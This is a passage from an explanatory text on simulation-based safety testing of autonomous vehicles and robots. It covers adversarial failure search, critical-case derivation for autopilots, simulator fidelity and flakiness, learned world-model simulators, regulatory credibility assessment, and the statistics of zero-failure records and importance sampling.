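The reward for each disturbance is the logarithm of its probability, which is close to zero for ordinary events and strongly negative for rare ones. A run that ends without a failure also receives a large penalty, which can be smaller if the run came close to failing. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total reward has the most probable sequence of disturbances.

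For example, suppose that in any second a simulated worker keeps walking with probability 0.9, stops with probability 0.09 and turns back with probability 0.01. A ten-second collision in which the worker turns back once and otherwise keeps walking scores about −5.6. If the collision requires three turns, the score is about −14.6. Ten seconds of uninterrupted walking without a collision scores about −101, which is −1.1 for the walking and a penalty of 100 for the lack of a collision. The adversary therefore learns to cause collisions with as few unlikely events as possible.

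ACAS X is a family of systems that warn pilots of nearby aircraft and advise them to climb or descend. In tests of a prototype, a failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The adversary used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries branching sequences of actions and devotes more runs to the promising branches. It found near mid-air collisions in simulated encounters with one other aircraft and with several. It was better than direct random sampling at finding these events and at finding probable ones.

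"Probable" here means probable in the simulator. If its designers assumed that pilots almost always follow advice promptly, the method will rank failures caused by slow pilots as unlikely, even if slow pilots are common. The search can also miss the most probable failure because it tries only some of the possible sequences.

### Deriving critical cases from the driving task

For simple manoeuvres, engineers can calculate where the difficult cases lie. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this for four open autopilots: the open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware, and the autopilots of the Carla and LGSVL simulators. The tasks were merging at a yield sign, changing lanes, and crossing a junction with either a yield sign or traffic lights.

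In the merging task, a second car approaches on the main road, and a third stands still beyond the merging point. The tested car must either wait or go. The calculation depends on how quickly the tested car can brake and accelerate.

When Apollo approaches at 10 metres per second, it needs 17.3 metres to stop, so the test starts it 17.3 metres before the merging point, the last point where it can still choose to wait. If it accelerates instead, it reaches the merging point in about 1.6 seconds. In that time, a car on the main road travelling at the 80 km/h limit covers about 36 metres, and it needs another 59.5 metres to stop. Apollo can therefore merge safely if the approaching car is at least 95.1 metres away. A similar calculation gives a minimum distance of 21.8 metres to the stationary car.

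These two distances define the critical case. Increasing either only makes the task easier, since any manoeuvre that is safe in the critical case is still safe with more room. The critical case also leaves the tested car a safe way to go ahead, which avoids the problem with AV-Fuzzer's accidents.

The researchers then ran tests at many distances around the critical values. Some failures occurred only within a very narrow range. In one set of tests, Apollo started from a standstill with at least 90 metres of clear road beyond the merging point. It waited when the approaching car started 85 metres away and merged safely when the car started 95 metres away. At 90 metres, it pulled out just as the other car reached the merging point and hit it in the side, although 59.5 metres should have been enough according to the calculation. If distances were chosen at random up to 320 metres, the range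 used in the study, only about 3% would fall between 85 and 95 metres.

Apollo was also inconsistent when it approached at 15 metres per second. It usually merged if the other car was 70 metres away, waited if it was 100 to 150 metres away, and merged if it was at least 160 metres away. Waiting was safe, but it made poor use of the road. Many of Apollo's lane-change runs ended with a software failure or with the car stuck partway across.

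The 2025 paper gives results for all four autopilots. The percentages below are the share of test cases in which each autopilot failed around the switch from waiting to going, usually because it overestimated how quickly it could cross.

| Task | Apollo | Autoware | Carla | LGSVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging at a yield sign | 0.8% | 18.0% | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| Changing lanes | 29.4% | Never changed lanes | 17.5%, and never changed lanes from two of four starting states | 10.5% |
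| Crossing at a yield sign | 55.4% | 61.2% | 47.5% | 58.1% |
| Crossing at traffic lights | 27.9% | 16.7% | Never crossed from two of four starting states | Unsafe from all four starting states |

The figures are high partly because the researchers placed the tests where the decision is hardest. Ordinary junctions would produce far fewer failures.

The 2025 paper also finds that four test parameters matter for a merge or a yield-sign crossing: the tested car's speed, its distance from the meeting point, and the distances of the other two cars. The other cars' speeds can stay fixed at their worst values, which are the speed limit for the approaching car and zero for the one ahead. In principle, testers can then cover a huge number of situations with a few critical cases.

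This saving depends on an autopilot that passes a hard case also passing easier ones, and Li and colleagues found that most of the autopilots they tested did not always do so. They tested the same four autopilots and four end-to-end systems (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive), which use neural networks to turn sensor data into driving decisions. Five of the eight, Apollo and all four end-to-end systems, sometimes crashed or broke a safety rule in a case easier than one they had passed. Depending on the system and the task, this happened in 1.7% to 7.3% of cases.

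An autopilot that passes a whole manoeuvre can still fail when a test starts it in the middle. Apollo needs 26 metres more to stop when a test starts it at 27.5 metres per second than when it slows through that speed while braking from 30. The 2024 study traced such differences to a braking rate that depends on how long the car has already been braking. Seven of the eight autopilots had this inconsistency in braking, and all eight had a similar one in acceleration. Carla's autopilot once crossed a junction safely, but hit the approaching car in a new test that started from a state partway through the same crossing.

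Details that should be irrelevant can matter too. LMDrive merged in front of a car 35 metres away, but when the researchers added another car ten metres behind the first, it waited for both. A tester who left out the second car as unimportant would have missed this.

Li and colleagues conclude that developers should design autopilots to be consistent, so that a manageable number of tests can cover them. They doubt that anyone can guarantee this for end-to-end systems.

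Even for a consistent autopilot, the method is limited because it assumes that the tested car has no defects and that other drivers obey the rules. In the 2024 study, the researchers also switched off an Apollo option that runs several threads at once and forced Autoware's components to run in a fixed order. This made the results repeatable, but it would hide timing errors like the deadlock that stopped Remote Agent.

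### Scenarios written by language models

Language models can write scenarios in the format a simulator reads, and their output reflects some general knowledge of what makes a layout awkward. Several tools use them to turn crash reports or written descriptions of operating conditions into simulated scenes. These tools need suitable documents, and some also need a person to correct the output.

Hodge and colleagues built a system that runs without either, on a single laptop. It searches for layouts that are difficult for the robot that visits numbered tiles in a circular room. One language model writes a layout of obstacles and tiles, a second criticises it, and the first revises it. The simulator then runs the layout 50 times. If the robot completes no more than 45 runs, collides more than 24 times in total or reaches fewer than 75% of the tiles on average, the first model writes variations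 on the layout. Otherwise, it receives short descriptions of recent layouts and must produce a different one. The language model thus replaces the random alterations used in an evolutionary algorithm.

The researchers compared 512 of the language model's layouts with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot completed about 80% of its runs on the random layouts, but it completed fewer and had more collisions on the language model's. One of the worst layouts surrounded the starting point with a dense cluster of obstacles and caused 144 collisions in 50 runs. The researchers could use the model's written description of each layout to group similar failures, which is harder with a list of coordinates.

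The comparison does not show how much of this was due to clever design. The language model usually chose ten obstacles and twenty tiles, the most it was allowed, while the random generators varied both numbers. More obstacles and tiles generally make a task harder, so a random generator with the same numbers would have been a fairer baseline. The model also put more than ten obstacles in some layouts, despite its instructions, and some of its variations turned a difficult layout into an easy one.

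The language model's layouts also varied less in position, with obstacles mostly along the eight compass directions. Hodge and colleagues recommend using random generation for breadth and adding the model's scenarios.

### What a search cannot find

All of these methods choose values for parameters that someone has put into the simulator. They can find combinations of values that nobody thought of, such as a heavy load, poor lighting and a worker coming round a particular corner. But they cannot reveal the danger of a wet floor if the simulator holds floor grip constant.

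Designers often leave many scenario parameters out of the search. Zhong and colleagues sort these parameters into five layers: the road (including its friction), traffic signs and lights, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, and weather and lighting. Most of the 32 studies in their survey vary the moving objects, and many vary nothing else. Huck and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated worker never leaves the usual walking path, so the search would miss hazards that arise when someone takes a short cut.

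This limit also applies to scenarios proposed by a language model. The model's training text includes wet floors and leaking pipes, but the simulator still has to be able to represent them. In the system that Hodge and colleagues built, a scenario can contain only stationary obstacles and tiles. A checking program flags any field outside the agreed format as an error, so it would flag a wet patch if the model added one.

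## Whether simulated failures match real ones

Suppose a search returns 50 simulated runs in which the warehouse vehicle hits a worker. Before the engineers change the controller, they need to know whether the real vehicle would have hit anyone. A simulator can produce false failures, which would not happen in reality, and it can miss real failures because it leaves out something those failures depend on.

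False failures waste time, and an engineer who tries to fix one may make good code worse. Missed failures are more dangerous because the fault stays in the vehicle while the test results look fine. They are also harder to study, because engineers have to start from failures that happened outside the simulator, whereas they can check a simulated failure by repeating the scenario with the real vehicle.

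Fidelity is how closely a simulator reproduces the aspects of reality that matter to the test, so the same simulator can have high fidelity for one test and low fidelity for another. A simulator that doesn't model friction will expose a bug that makes a vehicle visit loading bays in the wrong order, but it won't reveal that the vehicle brakes too late on a wet floor.

### Physics, sensors, timing and people

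Each part of a simulator can cause both kinds of error. Most of the examples below come from the systems described earlier.

| Simplified part | A real failure it can hide | A false failure it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Oz skids and stops outside the field | Oz speeds downhill because the simulator leaves out engine braking |
| Sensors | Flaws in a camera image make one stake look like two | A vision system fails to recognise a crudely drawn pedestrian |
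| Timing | Two threads wait for each other, as in Remote Agent | Oz stops too late because of a bug in the simulation scripts |
| Other people | A worker takes a short cut across the vehicle's route | A recorded car runs into a tested car that braked earlier than the original driver |

Some simulators can hide timing failures because they pause the simulated world while the control software computes its next command. Software that would run too slowly on the vehicle's own computer then appears to react instantly.

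Human behaviour is probably the hardest part to simulate accurately. Engineers can measure a tyre's grip or a camera's noise in a laboratory and put the result into the simulator, but a worker's reaction to a hesitating vehicle depends on the worker and on how many such vehicles they have encountered before.

### Bugs from the history of two projects

Researchers can find out what simulators miss by collecting bugs that developers have already fixed and checking whether a simulator could have exposed them. Sotiropoulos, Guiochet and colleagues (2017) did this for Mana, the rough-terrain robot at LAAS, in *Can Robot Navigation Bugs be Found in Simulation?* They found 33 bug fixes among fewer than 400 changes to its navigation code. Their simulator was crude. They added inertia, but it did not model slippery ground or the forces between the wheels and the terrain.

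They judged only one of the 33 bugs impossible to reproduce in such a simulator, which involved mechanical vibration when the robot turned on the spot. They reproduced 11 bugs and considered the other 21 reproducible in theory. Of those 21, 11 were general programming errors, mostly memory leaks, which other tools find more easily. Four were in a turning function that no longer existed, three affected data from a sensor that the simulator did not offer, and three would have required unrealistic planner settings.

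The figure of 32 out of 33 is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers demonstrated the result for a third of the bugs and relied on judgement for the rest, sometimes after talking to the robot's engineer. One obstacle was that the developers had not kept old configuration files, so the researchers recommend treating these files as part of the software.

A larger study from Carnegie Mellon University supports that advice. Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018), in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, examined ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones, model planes and rovers. They searched about 29,000 changes to its code and identified 228 bug fixes. They had expected most of the bugs to be impractical to reproduce in simulation, and found the opposite:

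| What the bug needed | Bugs, out of 228 |
|---|---|
| Physical hardware | 10 |
| Several events at the same time | 13 |
| Particular surroundings, such as wind | 22 |
| A particular configuration of the software | 81 |

Many of the bugs were simple. In one, a missing line of code meant that a command to release the parachute also started a motor test. A tester could expose this by sending the command to a simulated drone whose motors were supposed to be off. More than a third of the bugs depended on configuration, so running a simple simulator with many settings may be a better use of time than building a more detailed one.

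Both studies are biased towards bugs that somebody found, because a bug enters a project's history only after someone has noticed it, diagnosed it and fixed it. If a robot skids once a year on wet concrete, its operators may blame bad luck and never report it. Timperley and colleagues acknowledge that simple bugs may dominate their collection because they are easier to report and fix. They also could not tell, for many of the bugs, whether developers had first found them in the field or in a simulator, and a bug found in a simulator is bound to be reproducible in one.

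Studies that rely on past bug fixes can also miss failures caused by unexpected situations. When the warehouse vehicle slides on a wet floor, the code may do exactly what its designers intended, and the remedy may be drying the floor or giving the drivers a new rule, so no bug fix would appear in the code's history. The studies show that cheap simulation could catch many of the mistakes that programmers make and later repair, but they cannot show what share of all real failures it would miss. The comparison for Oz has less of this bias because it started from failures in real fields, though only 23 of them.

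### From the simulator to the test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated some of their simulated tests with a real self-driving car on a test track. They chose seven test cases, some safe in simulation and some unsafe, and made 23 runs.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 |
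| Safe | 15 | 1 |

In the first row, three of the eight runs were false failures, meaning the simulator predicted they would be unsafe but they were safe. The second row contains one missed failure. Fremont and colleagues attribute the differences to the car's dynamics, its sensors and timing. Repeated simulations of the same case also differed from one another, so some mismatch would be likely even with a perfect simulator.

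The first row has only eight runs, so even if they were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the share of unsafe runs would stretch from about 24% to 91%. Several runs repeated the same test case, so they were not fully independent and the real uncertainty is greater. The study also covers only one vehicle. Still, the simulator was useful for choosing what to try on the track, where each run takes far more effort, because the cases it marked as unsafe produced five of the six unsafe runs.

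The second row is only partly reassuring, because one unsafe run in 15 shows that a scenario can pass in simulation and still be unsafe in reality. That figure is not an estimate of the car's accident rate.

### ANYmal

Companies rarely publish how well their simulators predict failures. ANYbotics, which makes four-legged robots that inspect industrial sites, is a partial exception. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company adopted a search tool called Surrealist for its robot ANYmal. The tool starts from a simple layout, such as two boxes with a gap between them, and moves, resizes and rotates the obstacles to bring the robot closer to a collision.

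In a pilot study, the tool generated 429 tests against an experimental navigation program. The robot reached its goal safely in 40.3% of them, and a collision safety layer stopped it in another 42.2%. It had particular trouble with gaps narrower than 1.5 metres, where it either came too close to the obstacles or did not enter gaps that were wide enough. A second program succeeded in 71.2% of the same tests, with safety stops in 7.7%.

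The first tests targeted the first program's weaknesses, which could have made the second look better than it was. The researchers therefore generated 422 new tests against the second program. Its success rate fell only slightly, to 68.3%, and safety stops rose to 11.1%.

These figures compare two programs inside a simulator and don't measure how real robots behave. For evidence about real robots, the study relies on a survey of eight ANYbotics engineers after six months of use. They gave the realism and relevance of the tests an average of 4.3 out of 5. Half had no concerns about the gap between simulation and reality, and the other half had minor ones, mostly about sensor noise, moving objects and overly regular obstacles. One engineer wrote, "I never saw a failure case that we did not yet see with Surrealist".

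That comment can't hold for the whole project, because engineers found two new types of failure during field tests of the company's current software and then asked for simulated tests that targeted them. The survey is also weak evidence because only three of the eight engineers had used the tools themselves or were regular users, and the company keeps its counts of simulated and real failures confidential. The engineers' division of labour still seems sensible. Khatiri and colleagues recommend simulation for finding flaws in the navigation algorithm and physical tests for situations where the robot's perception may get worse.

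### The same test in two simulators

Engineers without a test track can at least run a scenario in a second simulator. If the system passes in one simulator and fails in the other, one of those results must be wrong.

Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, 2020) tried this with PeVi, a system that detects pedestrians and warns the driver. They built nearly identical scenes, with a straight road and one pedestrian, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. A scenario counted as unsafe if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and PeVi failed to detect the danger. They used a search to produce 400 scenarios in each simulator, then ran each set in the other simulator.

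| Simulator used for the search | Unsafe scenarios found | Still unsafe in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |

Of the 151 PreScan scenarios that became safe, 106 did so because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. In the other 45, they still came close but PeVi detected the pedestrian. The first group points to differences in how the simulators move cars and people. The second may come from their sensor models, from the pedestrian's movements or from PeVi itself. (The pedestrian was a man with swinging arms in PreScan and a woman who ran like a sprinter in Pro-SiVIC.)

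In both simulators, every scenario in which the car drove at 72 km/h or more was unsafe. A pattern across hundreds of runs may therefore be more trustworthy than any single run. But the study included no tests of PeVi on a real road, so the results do not show which simulator was more accurate.

The differences can be even larger between simple and detailed simulators. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 scenarios in both kinds to test Autoware Mini, a smaller version of Autoware, and the FrenetiX motion planner. For Autoware Mini, the simple simulator supplied exact obstacle positions and used a basic formula for the car's movement, while the detailed one, Carla, simulated the laser scanner and the forces on the car.

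Verdicts from the simple and detailed simulators matched in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but nearly all the matches were passes. Both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. According to the study's figures, the simple simulators reproduced at most about a quarter of the failures in the detailed ones. The precision and recall figures also imply that false failures were more common than missed ones, although the paper states the opposite.

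The difference was largest when another car cut in front of the tested one. Six searches in the simple simulator ran 3,675 tests and found no failures that also occurred in Carla, while six searches in Carla ran 1,920 tests and found 772 failures.

Simple simulators did well in the studies of Mana and ArduPilot, however, because they are good at exposing faulty logic. A missing line of code has the same effect whether the simulated drone weighs one kilogram or two. Simple simulators are much less reliable for close calls in traffic, because they have to reproduce when a car detects a pedestrian and how hard it brakes, which determine whether it stops half a metre before the pedestrian or half a metre after.

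Sorokin and colleagues combine a fast simulator with a detailed one. They run a scenario in the fast simulator if a trained classifier predicts that both would produce the same result, and in the detailed one otherwise. This found 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone in the same search time. But a pass in the fast simulator is poor evidence of safety. When they reran a sample of passing tests in the detailed simulator, 20% failed for a pedestrian scenario and 16% for a motorway scenario.

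Some researchers recommend routinely running tests in several simulators. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) calls these simulators "digital siblings" and uses them together to compensate for each one's weaknesses. This helps only where the simulators have different weaknesses.

### The same test twice

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nobody has changed the software or the scenario. Simulated tests can be flaky even when every run starts with the same random numbers, because small differences can still arise between runs. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency as possible sources. If a camera image reaches the driving software a few milliseconds later in one run, the car brakes slightly later and may hit something it previously avoided.

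Estimates of how common flaky simulation tests are vary widely. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) studied driving tests in Carla. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), a third of the scenarios in that study were potentially flaky, partly because of simulator bugs and the rendering engine. In the experiments for *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022), the share was only 1% to 5%, depending on the definition of a failed test, and the researchers discarded those tests.

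Discarding scenarios whose outcome varies between runs may be a mistake. Such scenarios often pass or fail only narrowly, and the real world varies too. It is usually better to run each one many times and record how often it fails. If a scenario fails in 20% of runs, five runs will all pass about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and an engineer needs 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

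Flakiness also makes simulators harder to compare, because a scenario that fails in one and passes in another may do so partly by chance. About a fifth of the messages between Pro-SiVIC and PeVi went missing, so Borg and colleagues repeated each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result.

### Learned simulators

In the simulators described so far, programmers write the equations and artists build the objects. Since 2025, several developers of self-driving cars have announced simulators that instead use a world model, a neural network trained on recorded drives. The network receives a few moments of video along with the car's steering and speed, and learns to predict the images that came next. In a test, the driving software receives the predicted images and responds with commands, which the network uses to predict the next images. This allows closed-loop testing without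 building a three-dimensional scene.

Engineers add further inputs to produce rare scenes. The British company Wayve presented GAIA-2 in March 2025. Its inputs include the positions of other road users, the weather and the type of road, so an engineer can place a car on a collision course or turn a sunny drive into a foggy one. Waymo announced its own world model in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and generates laser-scanner data as well as camera images. Because Genie 3 learned from a wide range of videos, Waymo could generate scenes its cars had hardly ever recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road.

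The search methods described earlier can only vary what someone has put into the simulator. A simulator built on a trained network loosens this limit. If the training data includes many wet roads, the network might lengthen a car's braking distance in the rain even though nobody gave it a parameter for grip. But it might also generate a convincing wet road on which the car brakes as if the road were dry.

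The public evidence does not show which of these happens. Developers mostly offer example videos and scores that measure how closely generated images resemble real ones overall. These scores are least informative for rare scenes, where there are few real recordings for comparison, and a braking distance that is two metres too short may barely change them. A more useful check would be to recreate real near misses that were not in the network's training data and count how often the driving software made the same mistake. Fremont and colleagues made this kind of comparison on their track, but the check would need far more than 23 runs.

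### Convincing a regulator

A car maker that wants to use simulated tests as evidence has to persuade the authorities that its simulator is good enough. The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle regulations has developed a method for this, called credibility assessment. UN Regulation No. 171, on systems that steer and brake under a driver's supervision, already includes it. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems and sent it to the forum for a vote in June.

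The UN's guidelines for testing automated vehicles divide a simulator's credibility into five properties. Capability is what the simulator can represent, and accuracy is how well it reproduces measured data. Correctness is whether its code and input data are sound. Usability covers how its users are trained and how the company manages it. Fitness for purpose is whether it suits the particular tests.

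To check a simulator's accuracy, the manufacturer compares simulated runs with physical ones. For an emergency braking simulator, it first states the conditions, such as speeds up to 60 km/h on dry and wet asphalt, and decides how large an error it will tolerate. It then checks the simulator's parts separately, for example by comparing the simulated tyres and radar with measurements. It also runs the same braking scenarios on a track and in the simulator and compares the stopping distances. Assessors review the evidence, including how the manufacturer chose the scenarios and tolerances.

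The approval covers only the stated use. In this example, the physical tests would support simulated runs at 50 km/h on wet asphalt, but not on ice or in a flood. A manufacturer can extend the approval by doing more physical tests, but only to conditions that someone has thought of and can safely recreate on a track.

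## What a clean test record proves

If the warehouse vehicle completes 300 simulated deliveries without touching anyone, it could still hit someone on nearly one delivery in 100, even if the simulator reproduces the warehouse perfectly. Ruling out lower failure rates takes many more runs.

### The zero-failure rule

Let p be the probability that the vehicle fails on any one delivery. It passes one delivery with probability 1 − p, and n independent deliveries in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1 in 100, the vehicle would pass 300 in a row only 4.9% of the time. An engineer who has seen 300 passes can therefore exclude a failure probability of 1 in 100 or more with 95% confidence. In general, n clean runs exclude a failure probability of p or more with confidence C when

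(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

For small p, this takes about 3/p runs at 95% confidence, 4.6/p at 99% and 6.9/p at 99.9%.

The 95% means that a vehicle with a failure rate of at least 1 in 100 deliveries would produce such a record no more than 5% of the time, not that this vehicle has a 95% chance of being good enough. If a company ran this test on twenty vehicles with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100, it should expect about one to pass.

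IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronics, uses the same arithmetic to set how long a history existing software needs before it can be trusted in a new product. The last column below comes from the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), which reproduces the 2000 edition of Part 7 of the standard.

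| Failure probability to exclude | Confidence | Runs from the formula | Runs in the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | about 690,800 | 690,000 |

Under the standard, these figures apply only if the test inputs follow the operational profile, meaning the distribution of inputs in real use, and the runs are independent. A clean result from a falsification search doesn't meet the first condition, because the search selects scenarios for their difficulty. If engineers adjust the controller until it passes a fixed set of 300 scenarios, those passes don't count as 300 independent runs, and repeating the set adds no evidence.

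Another condition is that the test detects every failure. If the oracle detects only 80% of collisions, the engineers need a quarter more runs to support the same claim. If it can't detect a certain kind of failure, no number of runs will reveal it. For example, the first oracle for the weeding robot Oz could pass runs in which the robot left the start of a row unweeded.

The standard adds that a record covers only the functions the software has used. Many programs contain a routine that checks for broken hardware. If no hardware broke during a year of recorded use, the routine never had to detect anything, so the clean record is no evidence that it works.

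If the record contains one failure, excluding a failure probability of 1 in 100 at 95% confidence takes 473 runs instead of 299. If the engineers repair the fault, they are then testing a different program. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the program for a long time without the repair causing a failure. Strictly, then, the count starts again after each update, although few developers would ignore everything they had learned from the previous version.

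### Road deaths

Fatal crashes are rare per mile, so the rule requires enormous test distances. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated these distances for fully autonomous cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile counts as a run, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars' fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

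| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, given a clean record | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

The distance in the second row is so large because an estimate that precise requires data on about 96 deaths. The distance in the third row gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. For an improvement of only 5%, that distance rises to 215 billion miles.

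The fleet of 100 cars is small by current standards. Waymo's 2026 recall covered 3,791 driving systems, and that many cars, driven as Kalra and Paddock assumed, would cover 275 million miles in about four months. Real cars would take longer because they spend part of the day parked or charging, but a large operator could now reach the mileage in the first row. The 11 billion miles would still take more than 13 years, and the software would keep changing during that time.

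More importantly, these miles would be driven after the company had put the cars on the road. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, compares this with aviation. Regulators know from statistics that most large airliner types have had low accident rates, but when they certify a new type, they have to judge whether it will be one of those or one of the rare types that kill many passengers.

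A developer could instead simulate 275 million miles before release. That would meet the required mileage, but the claim would still depend on the rule's conditions, including that the simulator is accurate enough for its results to count as evidence.

### Software that must almost never fail

Civil aviation has much stricter targets than road traffic. The best-known is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini note that this isn't extravagant, because a system that just meets the target would still have a probability of about 0.1 of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

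In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing to this kind of standard would take. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure every ten billion hours. A single copy on test would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce that to 114 years, but one failure is still too few for a good estimate.

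Extrapolating from faults already fixed may still require an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs. In one of them, repairs had cut the probability of failure per input from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They made the optimistic assumption that each further repair would reduce it by the same factor. The program would then meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

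Running the tests faster than real time helps in some cases. The expected wait for a failure is

test time per input × inputs per mission ÷ permitted failure probability per mission

A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second gets 360,000 inputs in ten hours. At a tenth of a second per test, testing it would take 1.1 million years. A system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing at the same speed. Butler and Finelli doubt that many real systems could benefit from this shorter testing time, because slower systems usually do more work on each input and someone or something has to check every answer. Still, their formula suggests that a component that rarely acts is easier to test than one that acts constantly.

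Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with the evidence. For an observer who starts with no opinion, the probability that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a thousand clean hours justify an even bet on the next thousand, and an even bet on a billion hours requires a billion clean hours first. An observer who starts with more confidence needs less testing, but the gap between the hours tested and the hours required is so large that the conclusion depends almost entirely on the starting belief. In one of the paper's examples, someone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours but will test for only a thousand must practically believe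 in the million hours before testing begins.

A good record with earlier products can't justify that belief either. If a development method has succeeded in ten out of ten attempts, the same kind of reasoning gives an 11/12 chance that the eleventh will succeed. A 1/12 chance of missing the target is far too high for an aircraft, and even this estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones.

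These limits have moved since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the oracle overlooks a whole class of failures, a billion clean runs won't remove that chance. They also denied ever setting a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. IEC 61508 includes a warning that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability in practice, and the 2010 edition keeps it, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

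### Sampling dangerous cases more often

Most runs drawn from the operational profile are uneventful. Importance sampling saves time by generating dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for it. As *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) explains, the tester draws situations from a different distribution and weights each result by a likelihood ratio. If p(x) is the true probability of situation x and q(x) is its probability in the test, the weight is w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The estimated failure probability over n runs is

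(sum of the weights of the failed runs) / n

Suppose a worker in the warehouse steps out from behind a rack on one delivery in 1,000. The vehicle hits the worker in 2% of these cases and never hits anyone otherwise, so its true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.02, or 1 in 50,000 deliveries. A tester who runs 10,000 ordinary deliveries will probably see no collisions.

Suppose the tester makes a worker step out in half of the runs. Each run in which a worker steps out has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Among 10,000 runs, about 5,000 contain a worker stepping out and about 100 end in a collision. The estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 10,000, which is again 1 in 50,000, with a standard error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need five million runs, 500 times as many, for the same precision.

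This works because the tester knew where the danger was. Suppose the vehicle also hits reversing forklifts, again on one delivery in 50,000, and the tester doesn't know. A forklift collision has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the 10,000 runs. Usually the tester will miss it and report half the true failure rate, with the same stated error of 10%. If one does appear, its weight is about 2, so that single collision makes the forklift hazard look ten times its real size. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that these errors cancel when averaged over many repetitions of the whole test, but a developer runs the test only once. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* describes methods that reduce the problem by looking for the most likely scenario in each separate dangerous region and sampling around all of them.

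Long drives are harder because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for every event the tester altered. If the simulator doubles the probability of 20 events, a run containing all of them has a weight of about one in a million. The weights then vary so widely that a few runs can dominate the result.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, dealt with this by altering traffic only at critical moments. They started from recordings of ordinary driving and trained the surrounding cars to make dangerous manoeuvres. Their training method discards long uneventful stretches, so the neural networks learn only from safety-critical data and the tested car meets rare events sooner, according to the university's own account (Michigan Engineering, 2023). Feng and colleagues reported that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000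 times faster. They also tried it on a real car running Autoware, which drove on test tracks among simulated traffic.

If that factor carried over to fatal crashes, the 11 billion miles would shrink to between 110,000 and 11 million. It may well not carry over, because fatal crashes are rarer than crashes in general and depend on details such as impact speed and who is in the car. The reduction also depends on how well the designers predicted the tested car's weaknesses. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) extends this work with test environments that adapt to the car.

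### Errors in the profile and the simulator

All of these calculations assume that the operational profile is correct. In the warehouse example, the estimate of one delivery in 1,000 might come from a quiet month. If workers step out on one delivery in 200, the true failure rate is five times the estimate. If the simulated brakes also work better than the real ones, and the real vehicle hits the worker in 10% of cases instead of 2%, the true rate is 25 times the estimate. The tester would still see the same 100 collisions and report the same 10% error, because that error includes only random variation in sampling.

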